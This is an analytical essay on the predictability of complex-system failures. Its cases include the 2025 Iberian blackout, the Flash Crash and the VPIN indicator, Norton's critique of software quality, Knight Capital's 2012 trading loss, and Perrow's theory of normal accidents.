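Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the sequence.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
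| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts. The voltage climbs. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
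| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |

Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29. Automatic defences disconnected customers as intended, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps with a shortage but also tends to raise the voltage.

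How much people could have known beforehand varies from one weakness to the next.

| Fact | Who could have known it before 12:32 |
|---|---|
| Spanish rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 | Anyone who read the rules |
| Plants with a fixed proportion of reactive power did not respond to voltage | The regulator, the grid operator and the owners |
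| Several large conventional generators met their target for reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time | Anyone who analysed the records, but the grid operator did not monitor this in real time |
| Staff had to switch reactors, the devices that absorb surplus reactive power, by hand | The grid operator |
| Relays at many plants disconnected them too early or without a delay | The owners, if they checked |
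| Small rooftop solar systems would disconnect as the voltage rose | Perhaps the makers of their electronics, but grid operators could not see these systems |
| The order in which plants would disconnect | Nobody |

The first four rows support the view that the danger was visible. The next two show how much of the evidence was scattered among owners and manufacturers who had no reason to share it. pv magazine reports that several owners had no fault records to give the panel, so the panel could not determine why some plants disconnected.

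The usual checks gave no warning, as calculations that morning showed that the grid met the N-1 rule, according to Digital Substation. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that an accumulation of circumstances went far beyond what N-1 covers. That may be true, but Red Eléctrica was also responsible for controlling the voltage, and a failure can exceed N-1 and still be foreseeable. Ordinary N-1 checks cover the steady voltage on the main grid, but many of the relays measured the voltage inside or behind the plants, where it could be higher.

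Official thresholds gave no better warning. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints the panel's comparison of the day with Europe's scale for classifying incidents. None of the power swings before the blackout broke any of the scale's criteria. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only deviations longer than 30 seconds.

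Albustami and Taha tested how much the missing measurements matter. Their method could certify 110 of the 185 disturbances in their simulated grids as safe with measurements from inside the plants, but none with measurements from the main grid alone, because 98 per cent of the plants then had too little data for a conclusion. The data are not from Spain, and the researchers checked the method only against simulations built from the same models. Still, the result strongly supports the claim that hidden parts can make a failure unpredictable even when the physics is well understood.

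They conclude that nobody could easily have predicted the minute-by-minute path of the blackout, but that its mechanism was visible beforehand. In a larger simulated grid that reproduced the mechanism, the method flagged the drop in renewable output that started the collapse, but it also flagged 45 of the other 73 disturbances on the list. An operator with this tool would have learned that the grid was fragile, which is reason enough to act, but not which disturbance would cause a collapse.

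ENTSO-E described the blackout as the first of its kind, but according to Power Magazine, the panel found its root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe and amended two recommendations from that investigation. Voltage collapsed in the 2024 incident, so it was a warning about weak voltage control in general, not about a chain of plants disconnecting because of high voltage.

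### Faster than people can respond

Speed mattered more in Spain than in Ohio. About 42 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some reactors off when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings. Operators had to decide to reconnect them, and doing so took time. The panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have held the voltage down. But the operators had made some of the relevant choices up to half an hour earlier, when they had more time.

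People have far less time to react in share trading. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden rises and falls. They counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, and they counted rises the same way. They found 18,520 such events, about 14 per trading day.

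For comparison, Johnson and colleagues cite a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that the king is in danger. The number of price jumps rose steeply at durations below about a second. They took this as a sign of a separate, all-machine phase of trading, in which many programs share a few strategies and crowd into the same trades.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offers a more mundane explanation. It covers the four most volatile months of roughly the same period and traces about two thirds of the jumps to one type of order, the intermarket sweep order. This order instructs an exchange to fill it immediately without checking whether other exchanges have better prices. The trader is supposed to send separate orders to those exchanges, but the rules protect only the best price on each one. A large sweep order can therefore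 be filled at several progressively worse prices on one exchange while better prices are still available on others.

If Golub and colleagues are right, many of the jumps happened when a single trader's order reached an order book with few offers, and didn't require a crowd of interacting programs. Their evidence on causes is more direct because they looked at the orders that started the jumps, whereas Johnson and colleagues inferred the crowding from the pattern of durations and a model. However, Golub and colleagues studied four turbulent months, which may not represent the five years that Johnson and colleagues covered. They also link the jumps to offers that other traders' programs post and withdraw almost immediately, so both explanations could be partly right.

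Neither affects the count itself. Thousands of price jumps began and ended before a person could have responded, which is good evidence for the claim about speed but not evidence that the jumps were hard to foresee. Car makers install airbags because they know in advance what happens in a crash that lasts a tenth of a second.

### How often, but not when

Even if nobody can foresee a particular blackout, past blackouts may show how often to expect one. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*. Large blackouts were much more common than they would be if blackout sizes varied the way people's heights do, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

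The tail looked like a power law, in which the probability of a blackout of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, and the probability of one at least that large is proportional to *x*^−(α−1). *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists estimates of α between 1.3 and 2.0 for North America, about 1.6 for New Zealand, 1.7 for Norway and 1.8 for China, though some estimates measure blackout size by lost energy and others by lost power.

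For blackouts above some minimum size, the table gives the share that would be at least 10 or 100 times that minimum. The last row uses an exponential distribution in which the average blackout is twice the minimum.

| Distribution of sizes | At least 10 times the minimum | At least 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 32% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 2.0 | 10% | 1% |
| Exponential | 0.01% | Practically never |

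A planner who assumed the exponential distribution would ignore the largest blackouts. With α at 2, blackouts between 10 and 100 times the minimum size do as much total damage as those between 1 and 10 times, because they are ten times rarer and ten times larger. With α below 2, the larger ones do more. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) reports a similar result for the western grid, where large blackouts carried more risk than medium ones. It also reports that the average size varied greatly from year to year, so a few years without large blackouts are poor evidence that a grid has become safer.

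#### Doubts about the power law

A power law is hard to confirm because most of the evidence comes from the few largest events. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) examined 211 US blackouts, of which only about 59 were large enough to belong to the tail. A power law fitted those well, but so did other heavy-tailed curves, and the data were insufficient to distinguish between them. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) has the same weakness, since its power law covered only 15 per cent of events when ranked by lost energy, under 10 per cent by lost power, and 17 per cent by restoration time.

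Whether the estimated average blackout size is finite can depend on how the power law is fitted. If α is 2 or less and the power law has no upper limit, the average is infinite. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) notes that a naive fit to all the data implies an infinite average, whereas modern methods that concentrate on the tail clearly point to a finite one. Real blackouts cannot be larger than the grid, but the difference matters to anyone who estimates future losses from past ones.

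Researchers also disagree about why the tail is heavy. Carreras and colleagues proposed self-organised criticality. The usual illustration is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time until it is so steep that the next grain may do nothing or start an avalanche of any size. On this view, growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity and each blackout prompts repairs, so the grid stays near the point where each failure causes, on average, about one more. The blackout data resembled the output of a sandpile model, including in their moderate correlations over long periods.

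That resemblance is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because other processes can produce similar curves. Weron and Simonsen's *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* used a 19-year series and found seasonal patterns and waiting times between blackouts that do not fit the sandpile model. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* offers a simpler explanation. City sizes follow a power law, and a blackout that cuts off a region is about as large as the biggest city in it, so the heavy tail might come from the distribution of city sizes and have little to do with how failures spread.

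Some simulations produce a power-law distribution of blackout sizes, while others produce either very small or very large blackouts with little in between. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile these results by varying how much overload lines tolerate and how they fail.

Researchers have found a heavy tail in blackout sizes in several countries, and its existence is fairly well established. Its exact shape, its cause and the frequency of blackouts larger than any on record remain uncertain. Using past frequencies to predict future ones also requires assuming that the grid stays much the same. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind caused by high voltage before April 2025, so an estimate based on earlier blackouts would have put the frequency at zero.

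### A warning indicator for markets

An early warning would be more useful than a frequency. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed to have found one for markets in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011). Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, and they withdraw if the losses continue. A lopsided flow of orders may be a sign of such trades, so the researchers measured how lopsided the flow was. They called their indicator VPIN, for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading".

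They divide trading into buckets of equal volume *V*, usually a fiftieth of an average day's trading, and calculate

VPIN = (1/*n*) Σ |*buys* − *sells*| / *V*

over the last *n* buckets, usually 50. Here "buys" means contracts for which the buyer started the trade. A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 buys and 300 sells contributes 0.4 to the average.

They reported that on 6 May 2010, VPIN for the E-mini was in the top tenth of its historical range by 11:55 a.m. and in the top twentieth by 1:08 p.m. It reached a record at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the mutual fund company's program began to sell.

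Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They calculated that the record came after the crash. They also found that VPIN added almost nothing to a forecast of volatility once they accounted for the amount of trading and existing volatility.

Much of the disagreement is about how to tell buys from sells. Easley and colleagues infer the share of each from the change in price. If the price has not moved, they assume equal numbers of buys and sells, and the more it has risen, the larger the share they count as buys. The table applies their formula to a single period, with the price change measured in standard deviations.

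| Price rise | Inferred share of buys | Inferred imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.95 |

A fall of the same size gives the same imbalance with the sides reversed, so VPIN tends to rise whenever prices move sharply, regardless of who is trading. In a later paper, Andersen and Bondarenko used exchange records that identify the side of nearly every trade. VPIN calculated from those records behaved in the opposite way to the version based on price changes.

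Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had altered the method and so had not tested VPIN as originally defined. The objection is fair when the

 question is whether VPIN's record high came before or after the crash, because the answer depends on details such as where the first bucket starts. It is less convincing against the test that used better data on buys and sells, because an indicator of lopsided trading ought to improve with better data.

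Even a reliable VPIN would raise many false alarms, because 5% of its readings are by definition in the top 5%. If a flash crash happens on one trading day in 1,000 and always comes with a reading that high, there will be about 50 days' worth of alarms for each crash. A trading firm might reduce its risk a little on those days, but an exchange could hardly close on all of them.

### Simulating a whole market

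Cliff and Northrop want to use market simulations to identify types of failure, not to predict when failures will happen. Researchers could run a market model many times, at national facilities on the scale of those for weather forecasting, and record how it fails. A regulator could also test a new rule in the model before applying it to real markets. Cliff and Northrop point out that nobody fully knew how markets would behave with the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash, or what would happen where different countries' rules did not match.

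Cliff and Northrop's best argument for simulation concerns what would have happened if the crash had come just before the New York market closed, leaving share prices no time to recover. They think traders in Tokyo would have seen a record fall with no explanation and sold, and that Europe would have followed the next morning. They call the actual timing mere luck. Their scenario is speculative, since a few hours' pause might have helped people work out what had gone wrong, but a simulation could at least compare the two versions under stated assumptions. Engineers did something similar during the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970, when they rehearsed repairs on models and replicas before sending instructions to the crew.

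The comparison with weather is weaker. Traders would change their behaviour if an official model found a weakness, and some might exploit it, whereas a forecast does not change the weather. Forecasters can check their models against the next day's weather, but a model of market crashes would have very few crashes to check against. The most important inputs, the trading programs, are secret and change often. A regulator could demand account-level records of past trades, but those do not show how a program would behave in conditions new to it.

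A market simulator is therefore most promising for comparing rules and finding types of failure that nobody had considered. The probabilities that Cliff and Northrop also want from it would be much less trustworthy, because they depend on how well the model represents rare behaviour.

### Hindsight

Once somebody has explained a failure, people tend to think they would have seen it coming. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about a little-known historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Some also read how it ended, and different groups read different endings. People who had read an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

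An investigation has a similar effect because it starts from the failure and works backwards. Suppose the voltage on a grid fluctuates unusually on 50 days a year, and one such day in 20 years ends in a blackout. The investigators will correctly find that the warning sign was present on the day of the blackout. But an operator who sees the same sign needs to know how likely a blackout is that day, and the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

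Repeated false alarms can also make a real danger seem normal. Cliff and Northrop describe how 64 space shuttle flights had lost pieces of insulating foam during launch before a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Each strike violated the design requirements, and each safe landing made the next strike look more like a maintenance issue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The strikes looked like warnings after the accident, but many people at NASA had previously taken them as evidence that the shuttle could cope.

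Warnings written before an event are better evidence of foresight than anything an investigator reconstructs afterward. There is some evidence of this kind for the Flash Crash. A US academic had repeatedly warned the SEC about such an event over the previous year, and Cliff submitted the final version of a paper on the danger to the British government nine days before it happened. Both had foreseen a type of crash, but as Cliff and Northrop describe the warnings, a shareholder could not have known from them to cancel a stop order on the morning of 6 May.

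## Quinn Norton on broken software

The warnings before the Flash Crash concerned one kind of event in one kind of market. The journalist Quinn Norton made a much broader complaint in two essays, *Everything Is Broken* (2014) and the later *Software is a Long Con*, published on emptywheel. She argues that ordinary software is full of faults, largely because its makers do not bear the consequences. If she is right, many failures that look like freak combinations of events begin with defects that somebody could easily have fixed.

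### The argument

*Software is a Long Con* opens with a conversation between Norton and a bridge engineer who thinks bridges just fall down. She suggests that careful planning, shared standards and regulation could make collapses rare. He answers that this would take too long and that people want bridges now. A friend then arrives and says that Russians are setting fire to bridges at night and knocking out their braces. Norton proposes fireproof materials and rivets, but the engineer only wants someone to catch the Russians.

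The bridges stand for software, and the friend is a reporter who had written about Russian hacking. Norton thinks that blaming attackers distracts people from the builders who left the weaknesses there. Across the two essays, her argument runs as follows:

1. An ordinary computer is too complex for any one person to understand.
2. Companies release software when it barely works.
3. Software licences protect the makers from paying for the harm it does.
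4. The makers therefore repeat old mistakes and leave faults in place, so faults accumulate.
5. Better software is possible, and people could have it if they demanded it.

Norton claimed that an average Windows desktop is too complex for one person to understand, and few engineers would dispute that about computers in general. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* describes something similar in incident response teams, where each engineer knows some of the components and they have to work out together how the whole system functions before they can repair it. But this does not show that software is bad, since airliners seldom crash even though probably nobody understands every part of one.

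Norton puts more weight on money and law. Software licences commonly offer a program "as is", without a warranty, and users accept the terms with a click. She contrasts this with ovens and dams, whose makers have to fix flaws and are liable if somebody gets hurt. She argues that insecure software, like pollution, is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it.

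Suppose a fault costs each of a million customers $5, and the maker could fix it for $1 million. Fixing it would save customers $5 million but save the maker nothing, so the maker has little reason to do it. If the maker had to compensate every customer, fixing the fault would save it $4 million. But if the repair cost $10 million, even a fully liable maker would pay the compensation instead. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to fix a fault only when the repair costs less than the harm.

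Norton cites how little attackers need to innovate as evidence that faults persist. They can still exploit memory errors in C programs and databases that accept unchecked input, although programmers learned to prevent both at least 20 years earlier. Weak incentives would explain this, but so would poor training. Norton herself says many developers don't know how much better software could be.

She is less convincing about email. She says that almost every attack begins when somebody clicks on an attachment or a link, but gives no figures, and she tells readers to share files through services such as Dropbox instead. One reader objected in the comments that a malicious file is just as dangerous on Dropbox. That objection fits her main argument better than her advice does, because if opening a document can give an attacker control of a computer, the program that opened it is at fault, however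 the document arrived.

### Price and choice

Several engineers replied in the essay's comments. Bill Kress argued that Norton had overlooked price. He said that bridges might cost a thousandth as much if people accepted ones that fell down within a year, and that anyone could then lay a plank across a creek and drive over it. He thought software buyers have chosen cheap, unreliable products because they would never pay a thousand times as much for a guarantee.

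Another reader, who had worked with computers since the late 1970s, said that testing gets exponentially more expensive as the remaining bugs get rarer. He gave the space shuttle's software as an example of thorough testing. NASA knew exactly what every instruction would do, but the guidance computers were so primitive that the crew had to load separate tapes for launch, orbit and the return. Shoppers already complain about a few extra seconds at the till, so they would not accept that kind of inconvenience.

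These replies show that nearly perfect software is expensive, but not that buyers have chosen the right balance between price and quality. A driver can see that a bridge is only a plank, but hardly any buyer can inspect a program. A careful company therefore has trouble proving that its product is worth the extra money, and a cheaper product may outsell it even when customers would have paid more for the better one. A reader named Andrew, a former structural engineer who now writes software, listed the visibility of the design as one way bridges differ from programs. He meant this as a weakness in the analogy, but it supports Norton's case because buyers can't easily judge what they can't see.

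Another objection is that users want things that conflict. No photo-sharing service can show a picture to five friends and guarantee that none of them will pass it on, since a friend can always photograph the screen. The public that Norton hopes will demand better software also made today's products popular. These points are a good answer to her 2014 claim that people lack private, reliable computers only because they have not insisted on them.

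That is a poor answer to complaints made on behalf of people who never chose the software. Norton asks why voting machines are so bad and why it is often illegal for anyone to review their code. Voters do not buy those machines, and the 50 million people who lost power in August 2003 had no say in which alarm program an Ohio utility used.

### Does mathematics make bugs inevitable?

Mike Estee, a software engineer, defended his profession on mathematical grounds. He argued that while bridges obey the laws of physics, programs are subject to the halting problem. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Estee concluded that software becomes impossible to prove free of bugs as it grows more complex.

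That goes further than Turing's proof. A procedure that cannot work for every program may still work for most of the programs people want to write. For example, a loop that counts to ten and ends will clearly stop. A checking tool can also return "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and programmers can then rewrite any code marked "cannot tell" until the tool can classify it.

In 2009, researchers in Australia published a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, do what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, which supports the readers who complained about cost. Such a proof also can't catch errors in the specification itself, such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice bug.

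Undecidability therefore rules out a perfect, fully automatic bug detector for all programs, but it has little to do with most everyday faults, such as a programmer forgetting to check the length of a list. Estee's conclusion was closer to Norton's than a reader might expect from his mathematics, since he thought the way to improve software was to change the economic pressures on the people who write it.

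### How many severe failures were easy to catch?

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the best evidence on how ordinary these faults are. The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious, user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many computers. They called 48 of the failures catastrophic because most or all users lost access or data.

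In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a minor error and then handled it badly. Programmers write code called error handlers to deal with such errors. For example, a handler might try again when a file fails to open. The table shows what was wrong in the 48 cases.

| Problem | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error, or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
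| The handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The handler contained a programmer's note to finish or fix it later | 2% |
| The handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have revealed the problem | 23% |
| The handler contained a more complex mistake | 34% |
| The cause was not a faulty error handler | 8% |

Simple tests or a careful reading of the code could have caught the first four kinds, which add up to 58 per cent. One handler with an unfinished note in it disrupted a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user who reported the failure had to connect to every machine to clean up. The failure is a good example of Norton's complaint that companies release software when it barely works.

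Yuan and colleagues also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the three simplest patterns. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. The developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these findings by publication.

The triggers were much more complex than the faults. Of all 198 failures, 77 per cent needed more than one event, and the order of events usually mattered. Searching through the possible sequences of events would be an enormous task, but a tester could force each error handler to run and check what it did without knowing which rare sequence would trigger it. This makes some failures easy to prevent even though they look unpredictable from outside the system.

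The 58 per cent figure is based on only 48 catastrophic failures, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and 21 of the 48 came from a single program, HBase. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out all the errors that handlers dealt with correctly. The study is also old, and later work is consistent with its finding but does not repeat the count. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024) reports that developers commonly under-test the code that retries failed tasks, and that recent studies link a substantial portion of cloud incidents to broken or unsafe handling of faults.

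### Faulty parts and faulty combinations

Calling software broken describes its parts, whereas Perrow's system accident depends on how failures interact. One of the more complex cases in Yuan and colleagues' sample involved both. A computer with faulty memory read blocks of data from a storage system, found that they did not match their checksums, and reported them as corrupt. It then did the same with the backup copies. The storage system accepted the reports and marked the blocks as lost for everybody, although the stored data was fine. Accepting such a report makes sense when a disk has failed, but nobody had planned for a single faulty computer that would report almost every block it read as corrupt.

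Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, offers a way to connect the two ideas in his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*. He wrote it about patient safety, but engineers who run large websites have adopted it. Cook says that complex systems always contain latent faults, and that they keep working because they have backups and because people work around the defects. A catastrophe requires several faults to combine, because one alone can't get past the defences.

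Cook partly agrees with Norton about why the faults remain. He says economic cost is the main limit on removing them, but adds that people have trouble seeing beforehand how a particular fault could contribute to an accident. They would have this trouble even if every company paid for all the harm it did.

If Cook is right, fixing individual faults may help more than one would expect. Suppose a system has 100 latent faults and an accident needs three of them at once. There are 161,700 possible sets of three. With 50 faults there are only 19,600, so removing half the faults removes about seven eighths of the combinations. This assumes that every combination is equally dangerous and that repairs introduce no new faults. Cook doubts the second assumption, and warns that measures taken after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled.

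His view also weakens a common kind of evidence that systems are broken. An investigator who searches a complex system after an accident will find faults, but might have found just as many the day before. To show that faults cause accidents, investigators would need to compare the system with similar ones that did not fail.

Other failures would remain even if every program were thoroughly fixed. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, observe that the parts of modern cloud systems are becoming smaller and simpler while their interactions become more complex and varied. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, recommend testing systems together. When they did this with Spark and Hive, two programs that process large data sets and often share data, they found 15 new discrepancies between them. Norton's reforms might lead each maker to test its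 own program, but someone would still have to test how the programs work together.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

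Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the customer had all the shares. The accident began with a series of decisions that did no harm when Knight made them.

| Date | What Knight did | Why nothing went wrong yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers | Nothing activated it |
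| 2005 | Moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg | Power Peg was not in use |
| July 2012 | Wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once activated Power Peg | The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on every server |
| From 27 July 2012 | Installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth | The exchange's programme did not start until 1 August |

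Shortly after 8 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares the customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

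Staff then tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which is usually a sensible response to a bad update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started to make the same mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island had done something similar when they followed standard practice and cut the water supply to the core.

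In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades and ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The account where these positions first appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

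The accident is a very clear case of the neglected software Norton describes. The SEC found that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented it. Monitoring the emails could also have prevented it, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. None of these measures required new technology or predicting how the accident would happen.

Still, Knight's accident was a system accident, in which several broken parts had to combine. Power Peg would have stopped by itself if its counter had worked, would never have started if Knight had used a new flag, and would not have been on any server if all eight had been updated. This is very close to what Cook describes, and the speed of trading made the router tightly coupled to the market.

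### Always one more bug

A week or so after the accident, Ellen Ullman, a programmer who became a novelist, drew a gloomier lesson in the New York Times, arguing that nobody can fully test a computer system (quoted in Cyborgology's *Recycling Ellen Ullman*, 2012). Firms build their systems from modules bought from several vendors, and they aren't allowed to look inside them, so a programmer on one side of a connection can only hope that the programmer on the other side got it right. "There is always one more bug," she wrote, and fixing it may introduce another.

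Ullman wrote more than a year before the SEC published its findings, which do not fit her account very well. The code that failed was Knight's own, and Knight was free to inspect it. Her remark about fixes better suits the morning's attempted repair, although that repair brought back an old fault rather than creating a new one. Edge's *A Crisis of Control* likewise attributes the failure to a bug hidden in Knight's new program, but the new code worked on every server that had it.

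Ullman's general point is probably true, but we can conclude little about Knight from it. The fact that some bugs are impossible to find doesn't excuse missing the ones that a second reviewer would have caught.

### Making the makers pay

Knight's case fits poorly with Norton's view that faults persist because the people who write software do not pay for the damage, since Knight wrote this code and took the loss itself. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular problem without asking whether its other systems needed better controls.

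Since July 2011, a federal rule had also required firms like Knight to have controls that would stop erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under that rule, but the accident had already cost Knight far more. Firms may neglect a rare danger even when they would bear the full cost, because they underestimate it or haven't noticed it. Making companies liable should help most with faults that regularly harm other people, and least with strange combinations of faults that no one at the company has imagined.

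Norton's claim that makers escape liability is also becoming less true, at least in Europe. In 2024 the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive that expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or the loss of personal data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A licence cannot take that right away, so an "as is" clause would be no defence.

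From Norton's point of view, the directive has large gaps. Businesses cannot claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have compensated an airline for flights it cancelled during the CrowdStrike outage. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Makers can generally also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence might cover some very obscure bugs, but it would be hard to use for an empty error handler.

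The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates companies before anyone gets hurt. It requires makers of most products with digital components to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to deal with new ones for a support period, normally at least five years. Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether either law will make software better.

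Both laws apply most easily to a fault in one company's product. When the harm comes from two programs that each work as intended, like those that priced a book about flies at $23 million, a court may struggle to say which one was defective. The directive partly addresses this by requiring courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. A maker could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination.

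## Are such accidents inevitable?

A second reviewer could have saved Knight Capital, and a price cap would have stopped the two Amazon booksellers. Perrow does not deny that people can prevent particular accidents. He claims that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have a system accident eventually, however well people run it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

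1. In an interactively complex system, failures can always interact in a way that nobody foresaw.
2. Tight coupling leaves people too little time to understand the interaction and stop it.
3. Safeguards add parts and connections, so they create new interactions while guarding against old ones.
4. Running such a system safely takes both central command and local discretion, and no organisation can provide enough of both.
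5. System accidents will therefore happen sooner or later.

### Inevitable but rare

An accident that is bound to happen sooner or later may still take a very long time to happen. If a system has the same chance *p* of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to *n* independent systems in a single year. If 1,000 independent systems each have an accident about once in 1,000 years, the chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

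| Yearly chance of an accident in each system | One system over 40 years | At least one of 1,000 systems in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 10% |

The manager of one plant can reasonably expect never to see an accident, but a regulator responsible for 1,000 plants should prepare for one.

The systems also have to fail independently. If all 1,000 ran the same program, and a latent fault in it brought them all down together once in 1,000 years, the chance of any accident in a given year would be only 0.1 per cent.

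The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, and Perrow's conclusion depends on a similar assumption. If engineers learned so quickly that the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of an accident ever happening would be only about 2 per cent. An accident can remain possible forever without being inevitable, so Perrow needs a reason why the risk will not keep shrinking. His best reason is premise 3, because if every safeguard brings new dangers, engineers may never get the risk close to zero.

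### Complexity is partly a choice

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, since nobody can fully analyse or test a very complex design. But they object to treating complexity as a fixed property of an industry, because engineers decide how much to build in. Nuclear plants, for example, all use nuclear reactions but don't all need the same layout. Leveson and colleagues suggest that Perrow wrongly generalised from the United States, where the nuclear industry had long used one basic design for political reasons.

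They also compare Perrow's chart with the accident record. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Perrow, because his theory is about system accidents and many mining deaths probably come from ordinary component failures. A clean record is also compatible with a substantial risk. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 5 per cent a year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 60 years without one. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much above 5 per cent a year, but it cannot show whether the risk is nearer 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

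A more serious problem is that Perrow, as he conceded in a footnote, might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, his chart is poor evidence that those properties cause accidents.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a modest form. Nobody can rule out an unforeseen interaction in a large system, but engineers can make one less likely and limit the harm it could do. Leveson and colleagues point out that a bakery may be full of complex interactions and still be safe, because it contains little that could explode or poison anyone.

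Simpler designs are often less efficient and sometimes cannot do the job at all. Perrow thought some technologies were not worth the risk, and said that the case for shutting down every US nuclear plant seemed clear. In his view, then, these accidents are inevitable only if people keep running the systems that produce them.

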